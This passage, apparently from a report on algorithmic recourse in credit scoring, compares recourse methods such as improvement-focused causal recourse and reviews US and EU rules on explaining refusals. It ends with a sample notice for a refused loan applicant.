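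Ceccon and colleagues compared this method with DiCE and the methods of Ustun et al. and Wachter et al., which all aimed for the most recent threshold. Advice from those three methods was only about 40% reliable. Adding a fixed margin raised reliability but made the advice harder to follow. The learned target did better than the fixed margin in all four settings, which combined a T of 1 or 5 with easier or harder changes. Learning which features to change further improved the trade-off between reliability and ease.

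The number of places is fixed whatever the target score, so if there are ten places and 25 people complete the changes, at most 40% of them can get in. The advice can therefore be highly reliable only if few people complete it in each round, and Ceccon and colleagues found that feasibility fell as they required more reliability or a longer T. They assume that features do not affect one another, and they do not prove that the learning settles on a good policy. An organisation with a fixed number of places could run a similar simulation before promising anyone that a given score will be enough.

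### Raising the score without improving

Suppose the applicant to the invented lender owes £900 on a card with a £1,000 limit. Repaying £400 lowers utilisation to 0.5, and so does getting the limit raised to £1,800. The lender's score is 0.6 either way, but only the repayment reduces the debt.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a favourable decision, from improvement, a favourable change in the outcome the model is meant to predict. In its example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid using a model that relies on symptoms. An infected visitor who takes cough drops can be admitted while still infected. Researchers call this gaming, although a person may do it in good faith because they were advised to.

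ICR looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after a | x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the good outcome itself, such as repaying the loan, and γ is the required probability. The model's decision does not appear in this condition. Because changing a symptom has no effect on Y, ICR recommends only changes to causes.

Acceptance still follows if the model's scores remain accurate probabilities after the action. Let t be the approval threshold and η the probability of approval. The average score after the action is γ, approved people score at most 1, and refused people score at most t. So γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which gives

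η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% get approved.

König and colleagues tested this on a simulated job application. Experience and a degree cause programming skill, which affects activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Causal recourse and improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR) both had a target probability of 95%.

| Method | Qualified afterwards | Accepted | Accepted by another model fitted to the same data | Average cost |
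|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| ICR | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |

The first two methods recommended that people polish their GitHub profiles. Causal recourse accounts for how features affect one another, but it still aims only at acceptance. Improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR) recommended getting a degree or more experience, which required far more effort on a scale the researchers set themselves.

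In a simulated Covid screening, people hid their symptoms on the advice of a counterfactual or of causal recourse with the same target, and other models fitted to the same data still accepted at least 99% of them. Retraining reveals gaming only when the new data include people who have followed the advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model of students' first-year college grades. After retraining on such data, the acceptance rate for those who had followed counterfactual or causal advice fell by nearly 80%, while the rate for ICR did not change. The action costs in these tests favoured gaming. ROAR's margin would offer little protection here, because it guards against small changes in the weights, and a gamed feature may lose all its weight.

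Advice to change a cause can also fail. In another of their examples, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, and the model accepts them. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom are unqualified, partly because they tend to be less able to work independently. If they all get degrees, only 18% become qualified. Once these new graduates make up a fifth of the training data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to about 43%, and the new model rejects them all. König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under some common assumptions about how the features arise. In all their experiments, ICR kept its acceptance rates.

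ICR's main weakness is that it requires either the full causal equations or a causal graph with no hidden common causes. A lender can partly check ICR's advice by recording whether people who follow it repay their loans.

### The effect on accuracy

Recourse can make decisions less accurate even when everyone who follows the advice improves. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) proves this for the most accurate possible model when the advice takes people only as far as the decision boundary.

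Suppose such a model approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance. About ten of those refusals are wrong, because those people would have repaid. If all 100 move to the boundary and their actual chance of repaying rises to 50%, the lender approves them and about 50 default. If they game the model and their chance stays at 10%, about 90 default.

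On census data, Fokkema and colleagues tested ten models with three counterfactual methods, and the estimated error rose in 28 of the 30 combinations. For logistic regression with the method from Wachter and colleagues, it rose from 21% to 30%. Nobody observed what happened to the people after they changed, so a separate model supplied the outcomes. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the estimates were too noisy to show whether the error rose.

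A lender that expects applicants to act on its advice can raise its approval threshold so that it still approves the same people as before. If applicants respond by gaming the model, they spend effort and nobody benefits. If they really become more likely to repay, fewer of the approved applicants default.

### The case for offering recourse

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its current form is not reliable enough for broad use. But in the example where people improve, the number expected to repay rises from ten to 50, a gain that accuracy does not measure. The loss of accuracy also depends on people stopping at the decision boundary. If the advice raised each person's chance of repaying to 95%, approving all 100 would be wrong for about five, half as many as before. The theorem is a strong argument against recommending the counterfactual that requires the least change, but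 a much weaker one against advice that aims for real improvement well past the boundary.

As an alternative, Fokkema and colleagues suggest explanations that help people contest decisions. These would help an applicant the lender refused by mistake, but not one it refused correctly who wants to qualify next year. Keeping the advice secret would not prevent gaming, since people can adapt to a model they cannot see. They would have to guess which changes count, and could spend a year on one that affects neither the decision nor their ability to repay.

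## What the affected person is told

US law requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons for the decision, and EU law requires an explanation that lets the applicant challenge it. Neither clearly requires lenders to tell applicants how to get approved next time.

### Principal reasons in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit has to give specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the "principal reasons" and rules out vague ones, such as failing to reach the qualifying score. Its official commentary sets no maximum number but says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so lenders usually give no more than four.

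According to the same commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A notice can therefore comply with the law without indicating the direction or amount of change needed, or naming anything the applicant can change. The lender also may not omit a principal reason, so a US lender that listed only responsive features could break the rule by leaving out an important feature that nobody can change.

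For scores built from points, the commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average, taken either among people who scored at or just above the pass mark or among all applicants. At the invented lender, people who only just pass average about 0.2 points for income and 0.3 for credit utilisation. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 8 and utilisation from 0 to 1, the averages for all applicants are 0.3 and 0.15. The refused applicant gets 0.3 for income and 0 for utilisation, so both methods select only utilisation. This is a better answer than the surrogate fitted close to the applicant gave, which was income alone.

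These methods need a separate number of points for each factor, which a random forest or a neural network does not provide. Cheon and colleagues report that companies typically use SHAP or LIME scores instead and list the top few features in the letter. These lists often proved unhelpful in their lending tests.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give the specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. It also warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on such a method must be able to check the approximation.

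The second, from the CFPB (2023), said that lenders may not pick reasons from the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when none of them is accurate. For the invented lender, the closest item might be "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would be wrong because the score compares debt with credit limits, not income.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It appears to have withdrawn the 2023 circular too, since the law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* mentions "multiple" withdrawn items on refusal notices and AI. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

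Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the Act and Regulation B do not depend on the circulars. But the bureau's stated view of how this duty applies to complex models, including its warning about approximations, is gone.

### Enough to challenge the decision in the European Union

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 22 restricts decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such a decision, the person affected can usually contest it, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

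The Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, even though it had profiled her as unable to afford the €10 a month.

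An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the company owed her at least four things:

- the personal data it had used
- the formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

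For the invented lender, such a list of intervals would be better than any surrogate. It would show that utilisation up to 0.5 adds 0.3 points and higher utilisation adds none, and that income above 4 adds no further points. The applicant could work out the rest. A model with hundreds of interacting features has no such short list.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, a company that assesses credit automatically must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm alone is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

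That last suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, but it is only a suggestion. It also concerns the past decision and may involve a change the person cannot make. Telling a 24-year-old "We would have approved you at 40" might explain something about the decision, but the applicant cannot act on it.

Surrogate explanations may not satisfy the words "actually applied" in the Court's test. The surrogate fitted close to the invented applicant has perfect fidelity there, yet it describes a lender that looks only at income. That seems unlikely to count as a description of the procedure this lender applied. The Court did not discuss surrogates, so this is an inference from its general test.

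Companies often object that an explanation would expose trade secrets. When they do, the Court requires them to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The press release does not mention a right to query the model, which would be the most useful kind of access for checking an explanation.

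### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

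Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a company takes "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply even when an employee makes the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions made without human involvement. Because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, it may be most useful to borrowers when an employee makes the final decision based on a system's output.

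An amendment complicates the starting date of Article 86. The Act has applied since 2 August 2026, with exceptions listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and Article 86 is not among them. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) had already given that date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, was published on 24 July 2026. It postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, and the new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027.

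The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk yet and that nobody can use Article 86 against the lender before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already part of the Act, and that the legislators did not change Article 86 when they moved the other dates. The applicant's reading seems more natural, but a court may have to decide.

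Under the amending act on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Read literally, this could also exempt a private lender with an old, unchanged model from Article 86. The lender would lose that exemption if routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

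The laws compare as follows:

| Law | Reasons | A way to change the outcome | Grounds to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Required | Not required | Only if a reason happens to reveal an error or discrimination |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Required: which data the company used, and how | Not required, though saying what would have changed the result may be appropriate | Required |
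| GDPR, Article 22 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A right to contest and to human intervention |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Required: the main elements and the system's role | Not required | Not mentioned |

BEUC, the European consumer federation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The purpose of Article 86 supports this requirement, but its wording doesn't include it.

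### Why reasons and recommended changes come apart

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes of an explanation. Justification concerns whether anyone should be using the model at all. Recourse is about changing a future decision. Contestability applies to a past decision, and they define it as giving the person enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it.

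They also stress that it is up to developers and institutions to show that a model is reliable, and that ordinary people cannot reasonably check this for themselves. But an affected person who contests a single decision has to find the error in it.

A recommended change can work and still hide an error in the applicant's file. Suppose a different lender approves anyone with an income of at least 5 or a utilisation of at most 0.3. An applicant earns 6, but the lender has recorded 4, and their utilisation is 0.35. The nearest approved point has a utilisation of 0.3, so the lender tells the applicant to pay off a little debt. The advice works, but the applicant was already entitled to approval, and a notice that mentions only utilisation gives them no reason to suspect that their income was recorded wrongly.

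Cases like this make Huang and Grote pessimistic. They argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, and that they can't provide some grounds for contesting a decision. One fault they discuss is a target that doesn't measure what it should, such as health costs used in place of health needs. A person could receive an accurate counterfactual from that model and never learn that it was predicting costs instead of needs.

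Their remedy is to let people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The applicant above could enter an income of 6, see an approval, and demand a correction. This is a good idea and puts little burden on the lender, but it does reveal something about the model. If approval depends on a single utilisation cut-off somewhere between 0 and 0.9, seven well-chosen queries are enough to find it to within one percentage point. This gives an honest applicant recourse, but a lender worried about gaming will want to limit the queries.

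The easier remedy is to print the recorded values in the notice. An applicant who sees "income: 4" will know without a query that the value is wrong.

The opposite failure is to give a true reason that the applicant cannot act on. "Default on an earlier loan" may be exactly why the model refused someone. They can check whether the default happened, but if it did, the reason gives them nothing to change. Replacing it with something actionable would improve the advice but make the notice a worse explanation of the decision. A lender that wants to both explain the decision and give useful advice therefore has to provide both kinds of information and label them separately.

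Neither is as neutral as it looks. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, treat the two together, because both highlight a few features and withhold the rest. They identify several assumptions behind the usefulness of either:

- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world. "Lower your utilisation" could mean repaying debt or asking for a higher card limit.
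- The training data show how changes in different features compare. In fact a typical change in income may be easy for one person and out of reach for another.
- The features matter only for this decision. An applicant who empties a savings account to repay a card may have nothing left for the rent.
- The model is stable, responds in one direction to each feature, and gives a yes-or-no answer. A lender that also sets interest rates might approve someone at 50% utilisation but charge them less at 30%.

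Explanations that disclose a few features are meant to leave people free to run their own lives. But to choose advice that suits an applicant, the lender would have to know a good deal about their life and make judgements about it on their behalf. Whoever chooses the features to disclose also has considerable power, since a different choice might have led the applicant to complain instead of repaying a debt.

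### What people do with explanations

The 2016 studies of LIME, including the one with wolves and huskies, tested whether people could find faults in a model. In another, crowd workers without machine-learning expertise used LIME's explanations to pick out misleading words, and removing those words made the newsgroup classifier more accurate on outside web pages. Nobody in either study had been refused anything or had to decide what to change in their own circumstances.

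The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment with credit decisions is closer to a borrower's situation. A person must spot a wrong decision before contesting it, and extra information about the algorithm made participants worse at this on average. That result counts against the idea that longer explanations protect people. The experiment doesn't show whether participants could have used the same explanations to get a loan.

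Binns and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared several styles of explanation in experiments. One style listed how much each input counted, roughly like a feature list, and another stated how much an input would have to change to alter the outcome, roughly like a counterfactual. The style affected people's sense of justice mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanation. A real applicant normally gets one letter, so the second result is more relevant, and it suggests that a lender can't expect much gain in perceived fairness from switching format.

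Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, found a clearer difference when the model treated people unfairly. They showed about 160 crowd workers explanations of a model that predicts reoffending. Explanations that stated what would have changed the prediction were better at exposing unequal treatment in particular cases, for instance when a different race would have led to a different result. These counterfactual explanations work rather well as grounds for contesting a prediction, but only because they could include race, which a search confined to actionable features would have left out.

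In an experiment on automated loan decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues (2022, *"There Is Not Enough Information"*) varied how much information people saw by adding further explanations to earlier ones. The amount of information affected how fair people found the explanation, and this perceived fairness was related to how much they trusted the system. In their comments, people asked for consistency, a clear direction for each feature, and advice they could act on. Because the explanations were cumulative, the experiment can't separate the effect of a counterfactual from the effect of seeing more information.

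Fairness ratings are a doubtful target because a lender could raise them with a well-written notice whose advice fails. None of these experiments followed anyone who acted on an explanation and applied again, so they don't show whether following the advice helps, which is the most important question for recourse. A lender could find out by randomly giving refused applicants either reasons alone or reasons with a tested change, then recording who reapplies, who gets approved and who repays.

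### A notice for the refused applicant

Until such evidence exists, the contents of a good notice have to come from the earlier tests of what goes wrong. Suppose the invented lender's applicant earns £3,000 a month and owes £900 on their only card, which has a £1,000 limit. The lender could write:

> We have refused your application of 5 December 2026 because you are using 90% of your available credit. Your score was 0.3, and we approve applications that score 0.5 or more. A higher income alone would not have changed our decision. We will approve you if you reapply by 30 June 2027, are using 50% or less of your available credit, and still earn at least £2,000 a month. We will apply the same rules to you until then, even if we change our model. With your present limit, you would need to repay at least £400. We suggest repaying £480, so that a small purchase does not take you back over 50%.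 We used two facts about you: an income of £3,000 a month and credit use of 90%. If either is wrong, or you disagree with our decision for any other reason, you can contact us, and a member of staff with the power to overturn the decision will review it.

Most of these sentences are claims about f that the lender has to test. "50% or less" covers a range, so the lender has to query the model at levels below 50% as well as at 50%, because some credit models approve at one level of utilisation and refuse at a slightly lower one. The sentence about income covers every possible income. The £2,000 condition is there because the lender refuses anyone who earns less, whatever their utilisation.

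The lender promises to honor the advice until its expiry date. A lender that expects to retrain its model could instead call the advice an estimate, but then the applicant bears the risk of retraining, which only the lender controls. If the lender can't keep the promise for six months, it should shorten the period.

The notice doesn't mention that a higher card limit would also get the applicant to 50%. Recommending repayment is defensible because only repayment reduces the debt, but an applicant who can't spare £400 might want to know about the other option. If the lender would be unhappy to see applicants raise their limits instead, its model has a problem that omitting this option from the notice won't fix.

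If an applicant needs to make two changes together, the notice should say "you would need to do both". Cheon and colleagues similarly recommend a warning in these cases.

When a person has no recourse, Cheon and colleagues suggest that a company could withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators. Notifying them is sensible, but the person should still be told the reasons for the decision, because US law requires lenders to give them and the person may need them to contest it. The lender should not suggest that acting on those reasons will help.

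Suppose the same applicant could repay at most £300 by the end of June. That would bring utilisation down only to 60%, and the lender would refuse again. After the reason, the notice could continue:

> We do not expect to be able to approve you before 30 June 2027. We checked every change we think you could make by then, and none would be enough. We assumed you could repay at most £300. If you could repay £400, please tell us, because we would then approve you. You can still ask us to correct your information or review our decision.

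The lender should state its assumption about what this person can do, because the assumption may be wrong. It should write "we checked every change" only if it did. If it searched without checking every change and found nothing, it should write "we did not find a change that would be enough".

If the obstacle is permanent, such as an age group or a record that never expires, the notice should state that applying again under the present rules will not help. This could save the person a year of trying, and they can apply instead to a lender with a different model.
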